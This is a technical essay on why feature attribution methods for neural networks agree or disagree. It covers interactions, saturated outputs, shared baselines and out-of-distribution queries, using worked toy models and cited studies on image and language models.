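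Some networks also multiply activations, as the gates of LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) do. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(2,1)$ the output is 1, which Integrated Gradients divides into 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. DeepLIFT, computed with the formula above and an ordinary gradient at the multiplication, assigns 1 to each feature, so its attributions sum to twice the output. With the separate rule for products that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016, it assigns 0.5 to each.

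Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply activations in every attention layer. Sarpong and Commey warn that the link between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients doesn't automatically extend to transformers. Consistent with this, Neely and colleagues found near-zero correlation between the two methods on DistilBERT. The identities are thus a serious concern for plain ReLU networks but much less of one for language models.

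All five methods also match on a linear model, where each gives a feature its weight times its value (with a zero baseline), and this agreement is more informative. Ancona and colleagues found a nearly linear case in a shallow network that classified film reviews with 87.3% accuracy. All the methods gave equivalent results, and their scores predicted almost perfectly what removing a group of words would do. The agreement indicated that the network treated each word nearly independently of its context. A match between occlusion and gradient times input is therefore evidence about the model. LRP matches gradient times input on a ReLU network whatever its weights, so their agreement provides no such evidence.

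### Fourteen methods as one expansion

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, rewrite the model as a Taylor expansion, a polynomial around the baseline. Terms containing a single feature represent its independent effect, and terms containing several features represent an interaction. Deng and colleagues prove that fourteen methods, including all those in the table above, score a feature by a weighted sum of these terms, with weights that differ between methods.

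Occlusion credits an interaction in full to every feature involved, and the Shapley value splits it equally. Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents, so a squared feature gets twice the share of an unsquared one. The lender's interaction, $x_1x_2$, has equal exponents, which is why Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agreed on the refused applicant. If the lender had used $x_1^2x_2$, the interaction would be worth 18 points, and Integrated Gradients would give 12 to missed payments and 6 to debt. The Shapley value would give 9 to each.

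The same breakdown works for the two-unit network without the bias. Alone, $a$ raises the output from 0 to 1, and $b$ raises it from 0 to 2. Together they raise it to 4, so their interaction adds 1 point. Occlusion gives the full point to each feature, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. The four gradient methods all give the whole point to $a$, so the two features tie at 2 points each.

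If a model has no interactions between features, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same attributions for any given baseline, even if the features have nonlinear effects. They usually differ when features interact.

In this framework, DeepLIFT has the same weights as Integrated Gradients, and Deep SHAP has the same weights as the Shapley value. But Deng and colleagues proved both results for one layer at a time, so the results don't guarantee equal scores for a whole network. The paper also describes gradient times input as a single first-order term. That is correct for an expansion around the input, as in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), but not for an expansion around the baseline. In the lender's model, the first-order term for missed payments, evaluated at zero, is 0, whereas gradient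 times input gives 6.

The experimental support is modest. ReLU networks have kinks and therefore no Taylor expansion, so Deng and colleagues tested seven of the formulas on a small sigmoid network for handwritten digits. First- and second-order terms reproduced the methods' scores to within 3%, but the baselines were close to the inputs, where a Taylor approximation works best.

### Methods as local linear approximations

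A different unification starts from LIME. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods fit a linear model $h$ to the network around one input:

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,\mathrm{loss}(f, h, x_\xi)\,\big],$$

where $x_\xi$ is a randomly altered copy of $x$. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether $h$ has to match the network's outputs or its gradients.

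- SmoothGrad adds random noise to every feature, and the plain gradient is its limit as the noise shrinks to nothing.
- Integrated Gradients multiplies the whole input by a random fraction between 0 and 1. Gradient times input is the limit as that fraction approaches 1.
- LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion set some of the features to zero.

C-LIME, a version of LIME that uses random noise, gives the same scores as SmoothGrad on average, even though C-LIME only queries the model and SmoothGrad needs its gradients. An auditor therefore can't assume that a "black-box" method and a gradient method will fail separately.

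The framework also predicts that some methods will still differ on a linear model. The gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, while the methods in the other two groups return the weights times the input values. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with an investor whose capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The second investment ranks higher by weight (10 against 1.05), but the first ranks higher by contribution ($105,000 against $10,000). Both rankings are correct, since the weight measures the return on each additional dollar and the contribution measures how much of the final capital comes from each investment.

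Han and colleagues found this division when they explained 100 predictions of a network trained on World Health Organization data to estimate life expectancy. The gradient and SmoothGrad produced similar scores, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed a second cluster. The division also accounts for much of the pattern of agreement that Krishna and colleagues had measured.

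The clusters also performed differently on tests of quality. When Han and colleagues set the supposedly unimportant features to zero, the five methods in the second cluster did best. When they added noise to those features instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that zeroes features will therefore tend to give high scores to all five methods in the second cluster.

Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the network over one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its worst error is at least the distance between the network and the nearest linear model. The theorem limits accuracy but not agreement, so several methods can match each other and all fit badly elsewhere. Periodic models are an extreme case. For $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$, the output is 0 both at the input and at zero. Occlusion, LIME, Kernel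 SHAP and Integrated Gradients all score the feature 0, although the output changes at a rate of $\pi$ for small changes in $x$.

DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation fall outside this framework. DeepLIFT is still not an independent check on the methods inside it, because it gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients on a ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero.

### Groups of methods in simulations

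Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, measured how far such families match on tabular data. They sorted the methods into four groups:

- plain gradients and SmoothGrad
- methods with a fixed reference, usually zero, such as gradient times input and LRP
- methods with a reference that the user chooses, namely DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients
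- methods that average over many references to approximate Shapley values, such as Deep SHAP

On the COMPAS criminal-risk data, they reproduced the conflicting rankings that Krishna and colleagues had reported. But when they compared the methods one feature at a time across defendants, the scores from most methods outside the first group correlated strongly.

Both results can hold because changing the baseline shifts a feature's scores by a constant. Suppose a model computes $x_1+x_2$, and the features average 0 and 2. For a person with values $(1,2)$, a zero baseline gives scores of 1 and 2, while a baseline of averages gives 1 and 0, so the top feature changes from $x_2$ to $x_1$. But the two scores for $x_2$ differ by 2 for every person, so they are perfectly correlated across people.

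Koenen and Wright then generated data in which they knew each feature's true effect, and trained 200 networks for each setting. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad hardly tracked the effects of continuous features, although in a separate test they were very good at telling relevant features from irrelevant ones when effects were linear. Most of the other methods agreed with the true effects and with each other when the data had been standardised by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising makes each feature's average zero, so methods with a zero baseline and methods with an average baseline use the same reference. An analyst who standardises the data can therefore turn disagreement into agreement without learning anything new about the model. Even with standardised data, gradient times input and LRP performed poorly when effects were strongly curved.

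Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. But their data were purely additive, with no correlated features or interactions. The Taylor framework shows that, with a shared baseline, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ only in how they divide interactions, so they must agree on an additive model. The simulation therefore left out interactions, the other main source of disagreement and the reason the methods differ on the lender's model. Koenen and Wright name interaction effects as a direction for future work.

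## Saturated outputs, where small changes show no effect

Methods with different formulas can also agree on a misleading answer when the model's output is saturated, meaning that it no longer responds to small changes in the features that produced it. In the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that computes

$$f(a,b) = \min(1,\; a+b).$$

At $a=b=1$ the sum is 2, but the output is capped at 1. Either feature alone reaches that limit, and setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. In a lender's model, $a$ and $b$ could mark two defaulted loans, where one default is enough for the maximum risk score.

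### Five methods that score both features near zero

The gradient is zero for both features, because a slightly smaller $a$ still leaves the sum above 1. Gradient times input is therefore zero too.

The gradient is 1 where $a+b<1$ and 0 where $a+b>1$, so SmoothGrad's score equals the probability that its noise pushes the sum below 1. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, that probability is less than one in a trillion. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is still only about 0.08.

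Occlusion sets one feature to zero, but the other feature keeps the output at 1, so the measured drop is zero. LIME also samples the variant with both features off, but a narrow neighbourhood gives that variant very little weight. If removing each feature multiplies the weight by $w$, LIME's score for each feature is $w/(1+w)$, which approaches zero as the neighbourhood narrows.

| Method | Score for each feature |
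|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | nearly 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 |
| LIME, weight falls to a hundredth per removed feature | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 |

If the lender's model had other features, all five methods would rank the two defaults last, and the refusal letter would mention neither. Three of the methods use gradients and two only query the model, so picking methods from different families wouldn't have exposed the problem. The problem depends on where each method evaluates the model. The gradient methods stay close to $(1,1)$, occlusion also evaluates the model at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and the output is 1 at all of these points.

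The zeros are all correct, because small changes have no effect here and neither default is necessary for the refusal. But it would be wrong to conclude that the defaults had nothing to do with the refusal.

### Why three methods give 0.5 each

Integrated Gradients moves both features from 0 to 1 together. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5.

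DeepLIFT's score depends on how the network computes the minimum, here as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$. Between the baseline and the input, the total inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is one half. Each feature reaches the network's output through two weights of −1, whose signs cancel, so each feature scores 0.5.

For the Shapley value, whichever feature arrives first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders.

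All three methods satisfy completeness, so each method's scores must add up to 1 here. The two scores therefore can't both be zero, provided the output is lower at the baseline than at the input. But completeness fixes only the total, so a method can still assign it to the wrong features.

### Saturated stretches inside Integrated Gradients

In the toy network, the flat half of the path contributes nothing to Integrated Gradients. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that real image networks behave differently. They split the path from a blank baseline to the image at the point where the output had completed 90% of its total rise, then computed the attributions from each part separately. They did this for 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks.

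| Network | Share of the path before the split | Size of late attributions relative to early ones | Similarity of the full map to the early part | Similarity of the full map to the late part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The late part accounts for only a tenth of the output's rise, yet it dominates the map. This is possible because large contributions from individual pixels can cancel, leaving the output level. If one pixel adds 3 and another subtracts 3, the sum doesn't change, but both pixels get large scores.

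Attributions from the late part of the path were also worse. Miglani and colleagues deleted pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, then repeated the test in reverse order, and measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better. On Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 for the early part alone, 0.25 for the full method and 0.16 for the late part. The order was the same on the other two networks. Integrated Gradients thus avoids the false zeros but can fill much of the map with noise from the saturated region.

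Later methods try to rely less on the saturated part of the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the stretch where the output changes quickly, and *IG2* (2024) bends the path according to the model's gradients. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to connections inside GPT-2 and improved the faithfulness of the resulting explanations by up to 17.7%. In its example connection, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path. This is a milder problem than the one in the image networks, because near-zero gradients add little to the average. They mostly waste steps, which matters when the calculation uses only five steps.

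### Redundancy without a flat gradient

The $\min(1,a+b)$ example combines saturation, where the output is flat around the input, with redundancy, where either feature alone is enough. These two conditions can occur separately.

A single feature can saturate a model with no redundancy at all. For $f(a)=\min(1,a)$ at $a=2$, the gradient is zero, but occlusion correctly reports a drop of 1. Redundancy can likewise occur where the gradient is steep. Take

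$$f(a,b) = a^2 + b^2 - ab$$

at $(1,1)$. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either feature goes to zero, so occlusion gives 0 to both. But the gradient is 1 for each. In both cases, comparing a gradient with occlusion would reveal that something is wrong. The two methods agree on zero only when the output is both flat and redundant.

Integrated Gradients can still fail when inputs are redundant. One example is $f(a,b)=\max(a,b)$ at $(1,\,0.9)$, where $b$ alone would produce 90% of the output. Because $a$ is larger all along the straight path from zero, Integrated Gradients gives $a$ a score of 1 and $b$ a score of 0. Gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT give the same scores because this function is a ReLU network without biases. Occlusion gives $a$ only 0.1 and $b$ 0. All five methods therefore give $b$ no credit, while the Shapley value divides the credit almost equally, 0.55 to 0.45.

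The documents that language models read often state the same fact more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long illustrated documents and found that for 19.5% of the questions in their main test sample, a needed fact also appeared outside the annotated location. They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and masked either the annotated location or every known copy of the fact. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of its questions correctly when only the annotated location was masked, but 53% when every known copy was masked. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 86% and 31%. Each model had only about 30 such questions, but the gap was at least 40 percentage points for all four models tested.

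Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse. Masking one location shows only whether that location is necessary, while masking all the copies of a fact shows whether the answer depends on the fact. Masking cannot show which copy the model read.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether two removal methods could tell which claims in an answer came from retrieved passages and which came from the model's memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, both scored close to the chance level of 0.5. Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, scored 0.541. ContextCite, which resembles LIME and fits a simple model to 64 random removals, scored 0.507. The paper's explanation is that when one passage is removed, the model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory.

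### Softmax units in language models

Transformers contain many units that saturate, including the softmax at the last step of a language model, which turns raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities that sum to 1. If a token has probability $p$, the slope of that probability with respect to the token's own logit is $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.99$ the slope is about 0.01, so attributions for the probability can become tiny when the model is most confident.

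DeepLIFT doesn't fully avoid the saturation problem. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues considered a sigmoid applied to $x_1+x_2$, with a baseline of zeros. If only $x_1$ is 100, it scores 0.5. If both are 100, each scores 0.25, although $x_1$ contributes as much to the sum as before. They recommended explaining the sum instead of the sigmoid's output. For language models, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains logits for a similar reason. The choice also affects rankings. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), attributions for the logit and for the probability of the same token had a rank correlation of only 0.62.

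Attention layers also use softmax, to turn token scores into attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For example, a weight of 0.001 reaches about 0.5 when its score rises by 6.9. The gradient at the starting point predicts an increase of only 0.007, roughly 70 times too small.

Most measurements of this error concern a model's internal components. Activation patching replaces a component's value with its value from another prompt and records how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the difference in values by the gradient, much like gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys, the components that produce attention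 scores, in Pythia-12B. Recomputing the attention softmax exactly, and using gradients only for the rest of the network, recovered many of them.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found the same pattern as in the $\min(1,a+b)$ example inside attention layers. Suppose three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The layer's output is 1. Removing one of the first two tokens shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both lowers it to 0. With $s_j$ for the weight of token $j$, $g_j$ for the output's slope with respect to that weight and $a_j$ for the token's score, the gradient is

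$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_k s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

The first two tokens have equal slopes and the third has no weight, so the gradient is zero for both important scores. Occlusion and gradients therefore both assign these scores no importance.

Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tried. The average ranged from 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset, and the counts also depend on the thresholds they chose. Their method, GIM, flattens the softmax when it computes gradients, to approximate the effect of removing several scores at once. It also changes how gradients pass through normalisation and multiplication. The softmax change seems to matter least. On yes/no questions with Gemma-2 2B, a deletion-based faithfulness score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax change, to 0.37 without the normalisation change, and to 0.09 without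 the multiplication change.

Saturated attention is only part of the problem. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect. They traced most of the error to nonlinear responses in later layers. This is compatible with the Pythia result, because they patched neurons and the outputs of attention heads, not the queries and keys that feed directly into the attention softmax.

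Integrated Gradients cut the error from 18% to 3% on one GPT-2 task, but only from 69% to 64% when Pythia-410M recalled facts. GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This may be partly because Zhang and Wang scored the methods against the effect of patching one component at a time, which is small for a redundant component, whereas GIM tries to estimate joint effects.

### Removing features together

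Joint removal can expose a false consensus about redundant features. Let $D(S)$ be the drop in output when all the features in a set $S$ go to their baseline values. The quantity to check is

$$D(S) - \sum_{i \in S} D(\{i\}).$$

For $\min(1,a+b)$, the effect of removing both inputs together minus the sum of their individual removal effects is $1 - 0 = 1$. A positive result means that the single removals understated the group's effect. For missed payments and debt in the lender's original model, the difference is $6 - 12 = -6$, because occlusion counts their interaction twice.

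*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) reports that removing both supporting passages harmed a model's answers far more than removing either one. This shows redundancy only if the harm exceeds the sum of the harms from removing each passage alone, since removing two passages with separate, additive effects would also do more harm than removing one.

Testing every pair of features isn't enough either. For $\min(1,a+b+c)$ at $(1,1,1)$, removing any two features leaves the output at 1, so only removing all three reveals the dependence. Testing every subset of $n$ features takes $2^n$ runs of the model.

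A check that takes less compute is to remove all the features that the methods agree are unimportant at the same time. This needs one extra run, and a large drop in the output shows that the methods were wrong about the group. Kramár and colleagues use a version of this for language models: they set aside the components with the largest effects, then patch random subsets of the rest to estimate how much they could have missed. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) builds joint removal into the method itself. The method trains a single ranking of components so that keeping those above any cut-off and replacing all the others preserves the model's behaviour. It scored 5.6 on the leaderboard of a benchmark for locating important components, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

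Removing only the low-scoring features misses the problem with $\max(a,b)$, because $a$ keeps the output at 1. An auditor also has to remove the top-ranked features and check whether a low-ranked one then matters. Once $a$ is gone, removing $b$ lowers the output by 0.9. As with any deletion test, though, the output may fall only because the altered input is unlike the training data.

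## A shared baseline hides the same features from every method

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value handled the saturated example well because they compare the input with a baseline rather than with nearby points. But when they share a baseline, they can all miss the same feature.

Suppose feature $i$ has the same value in the input and the baseline, so $x_i = x'_i$. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero. Occlusion replaces $x_i$ with an identical value, so the output can't change. For a Shapley value with a single baseline, $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ keep their input values and the others take baseline values, so adding feature $i$ to $S$ never changes $v(S)$. All four methods give the feature a score of zero regardless of how the model uses it, so their agreement is not evidence about the model.

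Gradient times input and LRP, whose baseline is fixed at zero, give no credit to any feature whose value is 0.

### A dark pixel that counts as evidence

Let $a$ and $b$ be the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the model be

$$f(a,b) = b + 2(1-a).$$

The output rises when $b$ gets brighter, and rises twice as fast when $a$ gets darker. It reaches its maximum of 3 at $a=0$, $b=1$.

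| Method | Black baseline (0, 0): $a$, $b$ | White baseline (1, 1): $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Occlusion | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Shapley value | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Gradient times input (always uses zero) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Gradient (no baseline) | −2, 1 | −2, 1 |

With the black baseline, the first five methods all assign importance only to $b$, but with the white baseline, the four that accept a baseline all assign it only to $a$. An analyst who ran those four with either baseline alone would see no disagreement.

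Both calculations are correct. The output at the black baseline is already 2, because $a$ is dark there too, and $b$ accounts for the whole rise from 2 to 3. Completeness holds, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem. The plain gradient does reveal it here, because its score for $a$ is larger in magnitude than its score for $b$, but it would miss $a$ in a saturated model.

A baseline can hide a relevant feature even when the model's output there is zero. Choosing a baseline with near-zero output is a common safeguard, and Ancona and colleagues justify the all-zero baseline partly on these grounds. Consider $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, which responds when pixel $b$ is brighter than its neighbor $a$. Its output is 0 at both the black and the white baseline. When $a=0$ and $b=1$, the output is 1, all of which is attributed to $b$ under the black baseline and to $a$ under the white one.

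The same thing can happen to a refusal letter. Suppose the lender's database marks a long credit history, $h = 1 - x_3$, instead of a short one. The formula becomes $x_1x_2 + 4(1-h)$, and every applicant gets the same score as before. But the refused applicant now has $h = 0$, which is also the baseline value. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value had ranked credit history first, with 4 points. Its attribution now drops to 0 under both, and under occlusion and gradient times input.

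Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found a related effect in tabular data. Sorting ages into bins or encoding race differently changed the importance SHAP assigned to those features. They warn that someone could use such routine data preparation to hide discrimination.

### Baselines for photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applied Integrated Gradients to Inception V4, a network that classifies photographs. With the usual black baseline, the map for a killer whale didn't highlight the whale's black parts. With a baseline of a different colour, pixels of that colour lost their scores instead, even if they belonged to the main object.

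They also give a medical example in which a model correctly learns that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar reading of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zeros it would get no credit for the patient's high risk score.

Sturmfels and colleagues then tried other baselines, each of which has its own weakness:

- The valid image farthest from the input never matches it closely, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence.
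- A blurred copy of the input gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours.
- Random noise matches some pixels by chance, although averaging over many draws reduces the effect.

To compare baselines, they removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how quickly the output fell. They didn't name a best baseline, but uniform noise and randomly drawn training images did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which may be the same bias Han and colleagues found in tests that set features to zero.

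The choice of baseline can change such scores a lot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three path methods on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a measure where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.27 with an average-coloured one and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The three methods ranked in a different order with each baseline, so a benchmark that uses only one may partly rank methods by how well they suit that baseline.

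### Adding a constant to every pixel

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the data without changing the predictions. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black background) to 1 (white stroke). They made a copy of the network for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so values ran from −1 to 0. In the copy, they changed each first-layer unit's bias from $\beta$ to $\beta - w\cdot m$, where $w$ is the unit's weights and $m$ is the shift, which cancels the shift exactly. Both networks had the same weights, gradients and predictions, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%.

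The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave different ones. In the second network's inputs, zero means white instead of black, so all three of these methods must give a fully white stroke pixel a score of zero. (Ancona and colleagues scaled their digits from −1 to 1, which made zero a mid-grey.) Integrated Gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because that value shifted with the data.

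Next they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift. The lowest pixel value is a single number, so it couldn't compensate for a shift that varied across the image, and the pattern changed the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline. Finally, they calculated a shift that would make the gradient times input map show a cat, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with both baselines all showed a cat as the explanation for a digit, although the cat had no effect on the prediction.

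The experiment is less damaging to Integrated Gradients than it looks, because if the baseline had shifted by $m$ along with the images, $x - x'$ and the attributions would have stayed the same. This fix requires knowing how the data was prepared, and it doesn't work for gradient times input or LRP, whose baseline can't move. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to cancel the shift would fix many of the methods, but that other transformations could still break them.

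### A network with a known background

Both studies lacked a true attribution to compare the maps with. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) got one in *AttributionLab* by setting a network's weights by hand. Each image has patches in four colours on a dark grey background, RGB (20, 20, 20), and the network outputs which colour covers the most pixels. Its first layers detect the exact colours and the later ones count the pixels of each. By design, every pixel of the winning colour counts equally in its favour, every pixel of another patch colour counts against it, and background pixels contribute nothing.

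Zhang and colleagues scored each map against this answer key using an $F_1$ score, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant pixels' importance the map captures). They set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with the default black baseline, (0, 0, 0), and passed with the true background colour. Occlusion also failed with the wrong baseline and became much more precise with the right one.

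Black and very dark grey look almost the same to a person, but the network responds unpredictably to any colour outside its list. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way to imitate how trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. With the black baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the background random positive and negative scores. A wrong baseline can therefore credit irrelevant features, as well as hide relevant ones as in the dark-pixel example.

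The paper says that DeepSHAP also needs the true baseline, but its result is mixed. With a baseline of zeros, DeepSHAP found the right pixels and passed when the scoring ignored signs. It failed when signs mattered because it often confused pixels that counted for the winning colour with pixels that counted against it. Since that run used only zeros, it can't show whether the sign errors came from the baseline or from DeepSHAP.

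A second hand-built network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and returns the remainder when the count is divided by 30. For this network, the default baseline is the true background, and LRP, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients all had near-perfect precision and recall on almost every image. Methods that share a baseline can therefore agree and be right.

Even this answer key relies on a convention. Flipping a pixel changes the count by the same amount whether the pixel starts black or white, but the key marks only the white pixels as relevant. The three methods match it partly because they also treat black as absent.

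### Averaging over several baselines

The obvious remedy is to use more than one baseline. In the dark-pixel example, averaging the attributions from the black and white baselines gives 1 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$, so both pixels receive credit. Expected Gradients extends this idea by averaging Integrated Gradients over many training examples as baselines, and SHAP's background data serve the same purpose.

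Averaged scores still depend on the reference data. If $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the pixels' average values in those data, the scores become $2\bar a$ for $a$ and $1-\bar b$ for $b$. When both pixels are usually dark, with averages of 0.1, $a$ gets 0.2 and $b$ gets 0.9. The score for $a$ is no longer exactly zero, but it is still far below the score for $b$, and every method that averages over the same data gives these scores.

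In the simulations by Koenen and Wright, methods that averaged over many references distinguished relevant features from irrelevant ones better than methods with a single average baseline. But *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background in photographs. *VARSHAP* (2025) describes another drawback. When the relationship between features and outcome changed for one group of cases, SHAP's scores also changed for a case far from that group.

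For tabular data, *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as their distribution matches the training data, and that the danger comes from skewed or deliberately manipulated references. Matching the distribution makes the scores more stable, but the scores of two methods that share a representative background are still not independent, because both methods measure importance as a departure from what is typical.

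Others choose the reference to suit each case. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) fills in missing features from records similar to the anomaly. For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends a realistic image that closely resembles the patient's but shows no evidence of the disease. These references are easier to interpret than a black square. But any pixel that is the same in both images scores zero under every method, so which pixels can receive credit depends on the software that generates the healthy version.

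### Baselines for text

A language model represents each token by a long list of numbers, called an embedding. An embedding almost never matches an all-zero baseline exactly, but exact matches do occur when the baseline is itself a token. *LIG* (2026), which traces how tokens influence each other inside a transformer layer, had this problem when it used a token as its own reference. The token's contribution to itself was zero by construction, so the method instead uses a rescaled score from an all-zero baseline.

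An all-zero baseline can cause other errors. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that this baseline made Integrated Gradients concentrate its scores on the earliest tokens of a prompt, and concluded that the method performs poorly for large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training the model to handle missing information. Its model, Steerling-8B, trains on text with some tokens masked, so it learns to treat the mask as missing information. Ordinary next-token training usually doesn't teach a model this.

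Results from a smaller model suggest that a learned mask may not be enough. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, tested four baselines on a model that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. The model was built from RoBERTa, which had learned from masked text. Removal tests gave similar results for zeros, padding tokens and average embeddings, while the mask was slightly but consistently worse. Fine-tuning may have weakened what the model had learned about masks. Similar average scores don't mean that the baselines ranked the same words highest.

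Averaging over real text avoids choosing a single placeholder, but it takes more computation. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains uncertainty in language models, used 256 reference prompts for one model and three collections of 1,024 for another. Many analysts will keep the software's default, as *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) did for Integrated Gradients. Two methods from the same library may then share a baseline that nobody deliberately chose.

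### The baseline as a choice of question

Defenders of baselines can reply that none of this is an error. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear what question the attribution answers, but warns that an average state used as a baseline may never occur in nature. In the dark-pixel example, attribution with the black baseline correctly explains why the output is 3 and not 2, and attribution with the white baseline correctly explains why it is 3 and not 1.

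The reply is sound, but it also limits what agreement can show. Four methods with the same baseline make the same comparison, and their agreement is no reason to think it was the comparison the analyst wanted. In the lender's re-encoded data, the row of zeros describes a person with no missed payments, no debt and a short credit history, whose 4 points the lender would accept. The refused applicant's history is also short, so it explains none of the difference between the two. Running a fifth method with the same zeros won't settle whether a refusal letter should use that comparison, because that depends on the purpose of the law.

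## Inputs the model was never trained on

Setting a feature to its baseline value can also create an input unlike anything in the training data. Training constrains a model's outputs only on inputs that resemble its examples. On other inputs, the output depends on arbitrary details, such as a network's starting weights or the way a decision tree split its data. Attribution methods that all test the model on such inputs can therefore agree and still reveal little about how it handles real cases.

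Most of the common methods make such queries:

- Occlusion blanks one feature and keeps the rest, which for a photograph usually means a black or grey square.
- LIME and Kernel SHAP blank random subsets of features, so many of their queries have several holes at once.
- Integrated Gradients with a black baseline passes through very faint copies of a photograph. With text, its path runs through embeddings that belong to no word.
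- Permutation importance, which scores a feature over a whole dataset instead of one prediction, shuffles that feature's column among the rows and measures how much the model's errors grow. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, point out that shuffling a pregnancy column creates as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

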